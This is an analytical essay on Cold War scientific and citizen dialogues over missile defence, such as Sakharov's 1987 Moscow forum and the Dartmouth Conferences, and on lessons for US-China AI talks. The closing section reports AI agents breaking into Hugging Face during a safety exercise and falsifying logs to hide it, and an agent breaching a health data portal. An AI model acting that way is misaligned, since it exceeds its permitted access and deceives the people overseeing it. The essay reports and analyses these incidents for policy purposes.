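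Von Hippel says that some Soviet nuclear strategists at the meeting criticised Sakharov heavily, but he does not name them. The Los Angeles Times reported that Soviet and foreign scientists gave Sakharov a warm reception at a closed round-table discussion. Both accounts may be right, since people could be glad to see him back and still think his advice was bad.

On the last day the participants gathered in the Kremlin, where von Hippel, an American, summarised the scientists' discussions for Gorbachev and a large audience. He included the recommendations of Sakharov, a Soviet dissident. In an hour-long speech, Gorbachev accused Reagan of scorning a pledge they had made in Geneva in 1985 to prevent an arms race in space, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Sakharov joined in the standing applause.

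| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 1986 | Gorbachev tells the Politburo to hold to the package |
| December 1986 | Sakharov returns from exile |
| 11 February 1987 | Stone and von Hippel visit Sakharov |
| 14–16 February | The forum meets in Moscow |
| 25 February | Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urges him in a memorandum to untie the package |
| 26 February | The Politburo agrees |
| 28 February | Gorbachev offers a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles |
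| 8 December | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

### What Gorbachev gave up, and when

The INF Treaty eliminated about 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Moscow had tied these missiles to limits on SDI mainly as a bargaining chip, because most of them could not have reached the United States. Giving them up did little to weaken Soviet retaliation against an American first strike, however well SDI worked. The treaty also eliminated the American Pershing IIs, which Gorbachev had called "a gun pressed to our temple". He could therefore have dropped the link between these missiles and SDI even if he thought the scientists were wrong about SDI.

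Soviet officers saw the decision as giving in to Reagan, but at first none of them wanted to oppose Gorbachev openly. They fought harder over his agreement in April to destroy the new Oka missile, whose tested range of 400 kilometres was too short for the treaty to cover. Gorbachev kept Marshal Akhromeyev, who opposed this concession, out of the part of the meeting where he made it. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes untying the package as only the first of several significant changes in the Soviet position.

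Sakharov had wanted Moscow to separate all nuclear cuts from SDI. After the forum, Moscow still tied cuts in strategic missiles to SDI. The State Department has published the American record of a meeting between Akhromeyev and the American negotiator Paul Nitze on 9 December 1987, the day after the leaders signed the INF Treaty. Akhromeyev said that a treaty on strategic weapons was closely tied to compliance with the ABM Treaty, which he wanted both sides to observe for ten years. He said the limits on missiles would lapse if either side began to deploy a nationwide defence.

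The Americans offered a separate treaty under which each side would be free to deploy new defences after an agreed period, with six months' notice. Henry Cooper, one of the American negotiators, said the United States wanted to deploy as soon as possible. To get round the dispute, his colleague Max Kampelman suggested that both sides could say they would comply with the ABM Treaty, although each knew the other read it differently. Akhromeyev promised to report this to his leaders.

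This record is hard to reconcile with Podvig's statement that the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue at a Washington summit in September 1987. The leaders met in Washington in December, and their negotiators were still arguing about missile defence on the second day. Podvig may mean, correctly, that Moscow no longer let the disagreement delay other business. Gorbachev and Reagan also agreed in principle to halve their strategic warheads.

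Moscow did not agree to complete a strategic treaty without a deal on missile defence until September 1989. By then SDI looked much less threatening than it had in 1987, so the Soviet Union took Sakharov's advice in full only when doing so had become less risky. The resulting Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) entered into force in 1994.

### Did the forum change Soviet policy?

In his book *Perestroika*, published later in 1987, Gorbachev wrote that his discussions with the forum's participants had made a great impression on him, and that he and his Politburo colleagues then decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". But he was writing for foreign as well as Soviet readers, and he had a good reason to present a concession to Reagan as a response to the world's scientists. The order of events is consistent with his account, but also with his having decided before the forum opened.

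Von Hippel says Sakharov "helped" to separate reductions from missile defence, but he also credits Yakovlev's memorandum and the work of Velikhov's group. Savranskaya and Blanton reject the view that Sakharov's speech broke the deadlock, because documents from Gorbachev's circle suggest that other people were responsible.

Yakovlev was the most important of these. He argued that Gorbachev had to sign an INF agreement first, and soon, if he wanted a strategic arms treaty with Reagan, because the Republican right was strong and an American presidential election was approaching. This argument was about American politics, so Gorbachev could accept it whether or not SDI would work.

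Yet Yakovlev's advice would have been hard to accept if Gorbachev had still been as afraid of SDI as he seemed to be at Reykjavik. Savranskaya and Blanton think this fear had faded by early 1987, partly because Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe the technology would work, but perhaps more because trust had grown after two summits. The scientists therefore probably did influence Gorbachev, but slowly and mostly before the forum. Their influence was not enough by itself, because in March 1986 he had told his advisers to get over their obsession with SDI, and in October he still insisted on linkage.

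Podvig's documents support the scientists' view that countermeasures were important, but not their view that the forum was. The plans to defeat SDI did make Soviet leaders more confident about cutting their forces. But the government approved them only in the summer of 1987, several months after Gorbachev untied the package in February, so the approved programmes cannot explain his decision, though early results may have reassured him. The programmes better explain the strategic cuts that followed.

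Podvig also found a Central Committee decision on the "tactical line" for arms negotiations, dated 26 February 1987, the same day as the Politburo meeting. It discussed the need to agree with Washington on which tests to allow in space. So Soviet leaders were still trying to limit SDI, but in a separate negotiation.

Another common explanation is that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with a race it could not afford. Gorbachev certainly thought the arms race was ruining the economy, but Podvig found no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added much to the burden. Most of the projects in that response never got beyond paper research, and moving resources to the civilian economy became prominent in internal discussions only in about 1988. The economy helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement so badly, but he had wanted one just as badly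 in October, when he turned down everything except the package.

Congress gave Gorbachev another reason to worry less about SDI. The Democrats controlled both houses from January 1987, and Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told Reagan that Congress would cut SDI's funding deeply if the administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of a space-based defence. Nunn's threat gave Gorbachev part of what he had sought from Reagan at Reykjavik, without any concession in return, and supported Stone's argument that American politics would restrain SDI. Von Hippel does not say whether Soviet leaders took the threat into account in February, but it must have made linkage look less necessary as the year went on.

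The forum may have mattered more as political cover than as a source of ideas. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel recalls that the scientists' public events were also for a Soviet audience, because Gorbachev had opponents at home and wanted to show them that the rest of the world supported him. Von Hippel thinks he had a part in these events partly through a misunderstanding, because the Federation of American Scientists sounded as if it spoke for all American scientists but had about 5,000 members. If Gorbachev was already leaning towards a separate INF agreement, the presence of eminent foreigners and the support of a famous dissident would have made it easier to announce. He would probably have made the same decision that spring without the forum, because Yakovlev's reasons did not depend on it.

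### Missile defence after the ABM Treaty

Stone's prediction held for about fifteen years. SDI never produced a working shield, but later presidents kept funding missile defence at about $5 billion a year. In 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea and Iran could have intercontinental missiles within five years. President George W. Bush made Rumsfeld his defence secretary, and in 2002 they took the United States out of the ABM Treaty. The missile defence budget soon doubled. By 2017 the United States had 30 interceptors in Alaska and California, as well as shorter-range ones on ships.

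This was close to the worst case in the Soviet memorandum of January 1987, in which the United States left the treaties after both sides had made deep cuts. It did not ruin Russia's deterrent, because thirty interceptors could do very little against Russian forces, and von Hippel writes that lightweight decoys could defeat them. Russia had also kept some Soviet countermeasures. On 9 February 1987, five days before the forum, the Soviet government had approved Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid a defence. According to Podvig, Russia tested the gliding vehicle again in February 2004 and presented it as a response to the new American defences.

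By 2016 Russia was nevertheless linking arms cuts to missile defence again, citing American defences as a principal reason for refusing to negotiate further reductions in strategic weapons. China was adding to its small force of intercontinental missiles, partly because it feared that American defences could neutralise its deterrent.

President Trump's Golden Dome plan gives both governments more to object to. Bush had justified his system by citing the threat from small states. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against major powers too, including interceptors in orbit to attack missiles in the boost phase and ways to defeat missiles before launch. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising. They objected to both of these features and complained that the plan ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons.

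These objections largely repeat the Soviet first-strike fear of 1983, because the plan would combine a shield with ways to destroy missiles on the ground. The complaint about orbiting weapons also resembles Gorbachev's, though he worried more about lasers that could strike the ground. Trachtenberg's view that such fears are out of date would not reassure Chinese planners, whose force is much smaller than the Soviet one was. The argument that the Soviet Union could safely cut its missiles depended on the country starting with thousands of warheads. In the worked example, a fixed number of interceptors matters most to the side with the fewest warheads, so China has more reason than Russia to respond to Golden Dome by building more warheads.

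## What the Dartmouth Conferences contributed

The organisers of the Dartmouth Conferences wanted prominent citizens who could get a hearing in Washington and Moscow. Unlike the scientists who argued about missile defence at Udaipur and in Moscow, most of these participants could not check each other's calculations. They were unlikely to settle whether an interceptor could tell a warhead from a decoy, but they could find out how worried or how stubborn the other side was. Much of the evidence for what the conferences achieved comes from the organisers, who had an interest in seeing them as worthwhile.

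### Rules for a private conversation

The two sides negotiated the rules in the spring of 1960. Stewart, in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021), explains that everyone was to take part as a private citizen, whatever office they held. This was awkward for the Soviet side, because the word "private" meant little in a country where law and practice subordinated everyone's interests to those of the state. The sessions were off the record and lasted five days or more so that people had time to eat and walk together.

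Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who started the conferences, chose Americans whose careers might break down Soviet stereotypes of the imperialist West. Alla Bobrysheva, a Soviet interpreter and coordinator, remembered a harsh argument about disarmament. In her account, the lawyer Grenville Clark stood up and, without arguing about weapons, said that Americans would never forget how many Soviet lives the war against fascism had cost. Everyone rose in silence and then applauded, and she thought the tone changed markedly afterwards.

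The Soviet Peace Committee, which organised the Soviet side, reported to the Communist Party's International Department, and the party at first wanted to use the conferences as a platform for official policy. Yuri Zhukov, a political commentator for *Pravda*, was the most persistent speaker in that role. By the early 1980s the participants customarily limited such speeches, which they called "dumping", to the first hour of a plenary session.

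Many people came back year after year. Georgi Arbatov, the Soviet specialist on the United States, attended the study group's Moscow meeting in 1967 and the Dartmouth meetings in Kiev in 1971 and Hanover in 1984. Someone who had heard him several times could judge whether he was repeating the party line or had changed his mind. Smaller groups also continued the work between conferences. These included a joint committee on trade by 1971 and, later, standing task forces on subjects including regional conflicts and arms control.

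Stewart writes that nobody expected the conferences to influence policy directly, and that they aimed to shape the ideas surrounding it. Graham (1973) made a stronger claim in *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding*, an article for the college's alumni magazine. He wrote that the participants knew officials would receive their recommendations informally and consider them seriously.

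James Voorhees, the conferences' historian, takes a position between the two in *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015). He calls it naive to think that dialogue dissolves differences, and adds that Soviet participants could not move far from official positions anyway. He thinks it can show which perceptions and reasoning lead the two sides to disagree, and which interests they share. It also gives officials a ready-made channel for messages. He says Alexander Haig, Reagan's first Secretary of State, used Dartmouth this way, and he quotes Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet participant who later became Russia's prime minister, on using it to "test the water" for governments' ideas.

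Voorhees worked for several years with Harold Saunders, one of the leaders of the regional conflicts task force. The Kettering Foundation, which administered the conferences, also co-published his history, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Dialogue Sustained*. He therefore had unusually good access to the participants, but he was not an outsider.

### Kiev, July 1971

The sixth conference met in Kiev from 12 to 16 July 1971. Two months earlier the American and Soviet governments had agreed to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defence, but the conference's formal agenda was trade, the environment and the United Nations.

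The fullest account is *Interview with Kosygin* (Church, 1971), a report by a participant, Senator Frank Church of Idaho, printed for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that October. It includes the conference's communiqué, both delegation lists and an article by Senator Mark Hatfield. He and Church were the first senators to attend. The other thirteen Americans included David Rockefeller, chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank, and James Gavin, a retired general who led the delegation. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, was probably the best equipped to argue about interceptors in detail. The Soviet list has 25 names, including four writers, a cancer specialist and several trade officials. It describes only one person as an expert on disarmament.

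According to the communiqué, the participants gave much of their attention to disarmament. They agreed that the arms race had to end and that the time was right for specific steps, but they did not name any. They also hoped that the governments' agreement of 20 May would soon lead to important decisions. That agreement was largely about missile defence, yet neither the communiqué nor any other part of Church's report mentions the subject.

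Hatfield's article may explain why the formal sessions produced so little. Soviet speakers began with routine attacks on American imperialism, until Gavin replied that the Soviet Union had armed America's enemies in Korea and Vietnam. Hatfield had hoped the session on the environment, which he co-chaired, would go better. But Evgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet weather service, blamed American greed for using up the world's resources and said that pollution would end when every country was socialist. Hatfield responded by complaining about how much fish the Soviet fleet was taking off the coast of Oregon. The participants eventually agreed on further cooperation between experts.

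At meals the same people were "more flexible and down to earth". Zhukov, the *Pravda* commentator, brought Hatfield a huge cake for his birthday. Any frank talk about missile defence in Kiev probably happened at the dinner table, where nobody was taking notes for the communiqué.

### What Kosygin told the four Americans

On the afternoon of 16 July, Kosygin received Church, Gavin, Rockefeller and Charles Yost, a former ambassador to the United Nations, in his Kremlin office. They talked for nearly two and a half hours. He had not met with American visitors for six months. Church wrote his account from his own notes and Yost's more detailed ones, and tried to leave out his own opinions of what Kosygin said.

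Church raised the SALT negotiations and suggested that the two countries could reach agreements without fully trusting each other, because each could watch the other by satellite. Kosygin called arms control the focal point of the relationship, on which many other problems depended. He said both sides knew they had more than enough strategic weapons, so an agreement had to preserve the status quo and not allow either of them "to take another leap forward". He admitted that difficult problems remained in the talks but said his government took them seriously.

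Either a new American missile defence or more missiles with multiple warheads would have been such a leap, and Kosygin did not say which he had in mind. In London and at Glassboro in 1967, he had argued about missile defence at length and heatedly. In Church's account of their meeting four years later, he said nothing about interceptors, shields or a first strike. By then the two governments were negotiating the details elsewhere, and he may have seen no reason to discuss them with a banker and a senator.

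Kosygin had much more to say about trust. He was not entirely satisfied with satellites as a way to check compliance, because a country could pretend to abolish its weapons and keep some in "closed laboratories". When Church described how suspicion had made it hard to get arms agreements through the Senate, Kosygin replied that he had seen no mistrust in Americans' faces when he visited Glassboro. He thought that opponents of agreements were manufacturing mistrust through the press, radio and television. Church suggested that the size of the two arsenals was a more important cause of mistrust, but Kosygin held to his view. He also complained about the zigzags in American policy and about politicians who attacked the Soviet Union to win elections.

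An American official reading this would have learned that the premier seemed to want a SALT agreement, resented American campaign speeches and was keen to trade. He proposed that American companies help to mine Siberian copper and be paid in metal. This was useful to know two months after the agreement of May 1971, but an American negotiator could not have learned from it what limits on missile defence Moscow would accept.

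Graham later cited the Kosygin meeting as evidence of the conferences' influence, writing that proposals for more trade at the 1972 Moscow summit originated in Kiev. His account of the meeting differs from Church's in several ways.

| | Church's report, October 1971 | Graham's article, February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| The American visitors | A senator, a retired general, a banker and a former ambassador | Four trade specialists |
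| Length of the meeting | Nearly two and a half hours | About four hours |
| Subjects | The environment, arms control, the United Nations and trade | Trade |
| Message for President Nixon | None reported | Kosygin's hearty agreement with the conference's recommendations on trade |

Church is the better witness, since he was in the room and had Yost's notes. The conference may still have helped trade. Kosygin told Rockefeller which Soviet committee to approach, and Rockefeller suggested a contact at the White House. But within nineteen months the story had grown in ways that made Dartmouth look more important. In the same article, Graham reported that Cousins believed the Soviet Union had relaxed its tax on Jewish emigrants partly because of concerns the Americans had raised at the seventh conference, in December 1972. His evidence seems to have been that the tax was relaxed after the conference.

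### Moscow and Hanover, 1984

By early 1984, SDI was a year old and relations were much worse. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in late 1983, as the first new American missiles reached Europe. In March members of the Dartmouth group met their Soviet counterparts, and Moscow then announced that it would not return to nuclear arms talks until the Reagan administration showed by "clear deeds" that it was serious about an agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Helps Lead US-Soviet Talks* reported that the negative Soviet attitude had surprised the Americans, because the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, had sounded fairly moderate a month earlier.

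The fourteenth conference opened in Hanover in mid-May and lasted four days. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984) counted 18 Americans and 12 Soviets, with Cousins and Arbatov as co-chairmen. The Crimson named a deputy finance minister, Stanislav Borisov, as head of the Soviet group. The agenda covered arms control, political and economic relations, and regional conflicts. The organisers admitted no journalists and issued no public statement. Robert Daley, the Americans' spokesman, would not describe the chairmen's opening speeches. He said the group was looking for "any other alternatives to not talking", and expected the discussion to concentrate on regional conflicts and trade.

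Neither account reports any remarks made in Hanover about SDI, a first strike or the new missiles in Europe. Someone probably raised these subjects, since Arbatov was there and Paul Doty of the study group chaired a Dartmouth subcommittee on arms control and the "search for security". Few Americans had spent longer than Doty discussing missile defence with Soviet colleagues. But the Crimson did not report what his subcommittee had done on SDI, or whether its Soviet members had offered any technical arguments beyond those that Evgeny Velikhov's committee of scientists was already publishing.

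Arbatov had also visited Harvard that month to speak to a project on avoiding nuclear war. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who helped organise the visit, said it was meant to explore ways of removing the causes of nuclear war at each stage of a crisis. The public evidence that Arbatov discussed crises with Americans that spring comes from the Harvard visit, not the conference.

Soviet diplomats were more explicit in official conversations. In late March Ambassador Dobrynin and his deputy, Oleg Sokolov, told two American officials over separate lunches that Moscow was very concerned about outer space. Dobrynin said the Soviets knew their anti-satellite technology was poor and assumed the American technology was great. He warned that the Soviet Union would do everything it could to catch up if the two countries did not control such weapons now. According to Time's *Surprise*, Chernenko said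 that spring that talks on missiles in Europe could resume only if the United States and its allies moved to restore the situation that existed before the deployments. The Soviet participants in Hanover rarely strayed far from official policy, so they probably took similar positions.

### Did Shultz use what the Dartmouth group had learned?

Voorhees writes that in 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz used information from Dartmouth about Soviet attitudes to help US-Soviet relations recover from the freeze of the early Reagan years. He cites no source for this in the article, but declassified papers support part of it.

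The most relevant paper, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, reports the two lunches. Richard Burt, the assistant secretary for Europe, briefed Shultz on the first of them on 28 March, and Shultz asked him for a version he could give Reagan that Friday. The memorandum describes how Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador in Moscow, complained to Dobrynin about mixed signals, because Dobrynin said that Moscow wanted to move ahead while people there were telling everyone that dealing with the administration was hopeless. Dobrynin answered that this had come "only" from Arbatov, who was not speaking officially. Hartman said that Arbatov, Valentin Falin and others had "turned off an important group of Americans". Dobrynin promised to report to Moscow Hartman's complaints about how they had treated the Dartmouth group.

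The American government knew within weeks what the Dartmouth visitors had heard, and its ambassador used it to press Dobrynin for an explanation. Reagan initialled the memorandum, which is unusually direct evidence that an unofficial dialogue reached the top of a government.

It is much weaker evidence that Dartmouth improved relations. The visitors had brought back discouraging news, which on its own was a reason to expect little from Moscow. Reagan had also already decided to try for better communication. Source notes in the U.S. State Department's document volume *February 1984–June 1984* quote his diary for 2 March, when he held a secret meeting about a plan to communicate with the Soviets. He wrote that he was convinced the time had come to meet Chernenko, perhaps in July. Six days later he and Shultz were still discussing arrangements for a private mission to Moscow by Brent Scowcroft,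 a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser.

Scowcroft's mission shows how easily such a channel could go wrong. He went to Moscow in the same month as the Dartmouth group, and may have travelled with it. Soviet officials offered him only a meeting with a deputy foreign minister. Dobrynin told Hartman that Moscow had thought the mission was a trick and had deliberately offered a lower-ranking official. Hartman protested that he had gone over the trip in detail with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. If Scowcroft travelled with the Dartmouth members, some of the coldness they met may have been a reaction to his mission, and they could have mistaken a quarrel about protocol for a general Soviet mood.

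Other channels gave a different impression. In mid-March, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, met a Soviet contact named Menshikov in a New York hotel bar. Matlock reported a "total lack of polemics" and a wish to talk at length about the missiles in Europe. He wondered whether Moscow was looking for a way out. Shultz had several readings of Soviet attitudes, and the one from Dartmouth was among the most pessimistic.

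Voorhees may have had other evidence, such as Shultz's recollection or reports from the Hanover meeting. But the March papers support only the smaller claim that Dartmouth supplied one of several reports on Soviet attitudes and gave the ambassador something specific to complain about.

### Technical beliefs and political mood

The accounts of Kiev and Hanover don't show anyone changing his mind about whether missile defence would work. Hardly anyone at Kiev could have argued the question, and the two governments had already agreed to seek a treaty. Doty's subcommittee is the most likely exception, because it put someone who could argue it in charge of the conferences. But by 1984 the Soviet specialists already had their own technical case against SDI, and the subcommittee did not include the Washington officials who still needed persuading.

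Dartmouth participants were better placed to report mood and intentions, and the record shows that they did so on both occasions. Even these reports were less reliable than they might seem, because in 1984 the Americans had to decide how much weight to give Arbatov. His pessimism was worth reporting to Shultz because he was a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee. But he held no government post. His private status allowed him to talk to Americans at such a bad time, but it also meant that Dobrynin could easily disown his remarks on Moscow's behalf.

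His pessimism proved right for the rest of the year. At the end of June the Soviet Union proposed talks in Vienna on preventing the militarisation of space, and within a month the two governments were blaming each other for the failure to hold them. The U.S. State Department's *June 1984–October 1984* quotes a personal note that Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in July. Dam thought that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, would not accept negotiations on SDI and that Reagan probably would not either, but that Moscow was unlikely to negotiate on offensive weapons without some movement on SDI. Dam had described linkage accurately two months after Hanover. Washington understood the Soviet position well and disagreed about it internally, so a clearer account of Soviet attitudes would not have helped much.

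Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, doubted during the Hanover meeting that it would affect Soviet-American relations. Other professors told the Crimson that Moscow usually made its major moves through official channels. It did so in January 1985, after Reagan's re-election, when Shultz and Gromyko agreed to open new talks on nuclear and space weapons, according to the Office of the Historian. By then, the Dartmouth participants had kept talking through more than a year without formal negotiations on nuclear weapons, which was roughly what Daley had said they were trying to do.

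## What the precedent offers to dialogues on AI

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Scientists had argued about missile defence in private for more than five years before official negotiations began. Officials and unofficial groups are discussing AI at the same time, so private talks are needed less to start a conversation than to improve one.

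### The official dialogue

The first round took place that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names the dialogue's leaders as the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It was the first round under this arrangement, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

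Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, in the name of the talks where Beijing uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

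Most of what is publicly known about the agenda comes from Bessent. He mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

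The White House had promised another exchange by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. UDN gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams were still working out the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met as planned.

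The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside Xinhua's, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's account alone would suggest that China had accepted a specific military limit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

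### The unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, are the closest in form to the early Pugwash conferences. They began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants, who have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, publish joint statements. The Beijing statement proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The Shanghai statement called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

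Other groups are smaller and less public. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members have worked on a shared glossary. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that employees of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

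It is hard to tell whether these meetings influenced the official agenda. The scientists in Shanghai wanted safety checks before deployment, and sixteen months later US Treasury Secretary Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The law scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. But AI companies and government institutes were already testing models for their own reasons before the Shanghai meeting, and Bessent could have got the idea from any of them. It is similarly hard to tell how much the Cold War scientists' meetings contributed to the ABM Treaty.

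### How a lead in AI could look like a shield

The AI fear most like the Cold War one is that a country with much better AI could disarm its rival. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. It might also help a missile defence tell warheads from decoys. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can do these things well enough to matter, but Soviet leaders were alarmed by SDI before anyone in Moscow had analysed it.

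The earlier worked example shows how these uses would reinforce each other. In that example, the attacker had 300 interceptors and fired three at each of the 100 warheads that survived its first strike, and about 3 got through. If AI let the attacker find and destroy half of those 100 before launch, it could fire six interceptors at each of the remaining 50. The expected number to get through would then fall to about 0.04, with no increase in the number of interceptors or in how well each one works.

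American officials describe their lead in AI as protection. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were reportedly using for cyberattacks, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Chinese-language version of a Reuters report. General Talensky similarly claimed that missile defence threatens only attackers, but this argument is weaker for AI. An interceptor is used against incoming missiles, while a model that can find the weak points in its owner's software can also find them in anyone else's. It is therefore reasonable to worry about AI as an offensive weapon, though Shchukin's similar worry about interceptors was rather far-fetched.

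In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang consider how a rival might respond to such a lead. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state close to sole control of it would threaten the survival of other states, which would therefore sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from trying to dominate. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

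The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the order of events is different. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so a government that is unsure what its rival is doing can wait. Under the AI version, the threatened state has to act before its rival succeeds, and waiting too long could be fatal. This is closer to the crisis instability that American critics of missile defence feared than to the deterrence they wanted to protect.

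Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that it is hard to know when to act, because there is no agreed point at which a rival's research becomes intolerable, and that sabotage may fail, or only delay a project while provoking a wider conflict. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government could miss a real breakthrough that did not need a huge data centre, or mistake ordinary commercial research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to discuss the rules in advance. That is a good reason for a dialogue even if their theory of deterrence is wrong.

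AI also differs from missile defence in the risk of losing control of it. Nobody at Pugwash worried about interceptors choosing their own targets. In an essay published in November 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reported. If he is right, the winner of the race might not be able to use its victory. That risk gives the two governments a reason to cooperate that Moscow and Washington did not have in the 1960s, but only if their leaders believe it is real.

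### What nobody can count

McNamara could estimate how many dollars the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset one American dollar of missile defence. AI has no such exchange ratio, because nobody has agreed on what to measure. A lead in months sounds like a natural unit, but its value depends on how fast the technology is moving:

Relative advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every four months. A country six months ahead has systems about 2.8 times as capable by that measure. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same six-month lead makes its systems 8 times as capable. Two delegations could agree that the gap was six months and still disagree about whether it was becoming more dangerous. Nobody knows whether a factor of 8 would let one military disarm another or make no difference.

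The cost of catching up is just as uncertain. If the follower can copy published methods or steal a trained model, it can erase an expensive lead very cheaply. But if the leader's AI systems speed up its research, the gap may widen however much the follower spends. For interceptors, physicists on both sides could at least put numbers into the same formula.

Satellites could check the limits in the ABM Treaty, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Advanced chips and large data centres are easier to count, so they are the obvious things for a treaty to limit, but recent American experience suggests that even counting them would be hard. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron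 curtain' through export curbs*. Washington had also just moved to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries, which a count of the chips inside China would have missed. If the United States has trouble tracking its own exports, it would have more trouble checking a rival's total.

Private companies hold much of the knowledge that governments would need. The Soviet scientists at the 1967 meeting could not or would not explain the Tallinn defences, but somebody in their government could have. An American official today may not know what a company's unreleased model can do. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government will need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident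 must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to handle the reports.

Inviting AI companies to unofficial talks would bring in people who know the systems, but those people would also have trade secrets to protect and products to sell. An engineer who calls a rival's model dangerous may be right and still have a commercial reason to say so. Wiesner and Ruina had no commercial reason to oppose their own country's missile defence.

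Missile technology changed slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. When the treaty was signed, eight years after the Udaipur conference, the interceptors around Moscow were still of the same basic type. A group that meets once a year to discuss AI may find that its previous conclusions are about systems no longer in use. It would do better to concentrate on things that outlast a particular model, such as who calls whom after an accident and what records a laboratory keeps.

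### A timely subject, lasting networks and common interests

Kubbig warns that Pugwash's early successes are difficult to carry over to the present, but he identifies three conditions behind them: a subject introduced at the right moment, lasting networks and a search for common interests.

Accidents with AI agents easily meet the first condition. According to VOA's report on the incident channel, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Officials now have real cases to discuss, whereas in 1964 the Americans were asking Soviet colleagues to worry about an arms race that had hardly started.

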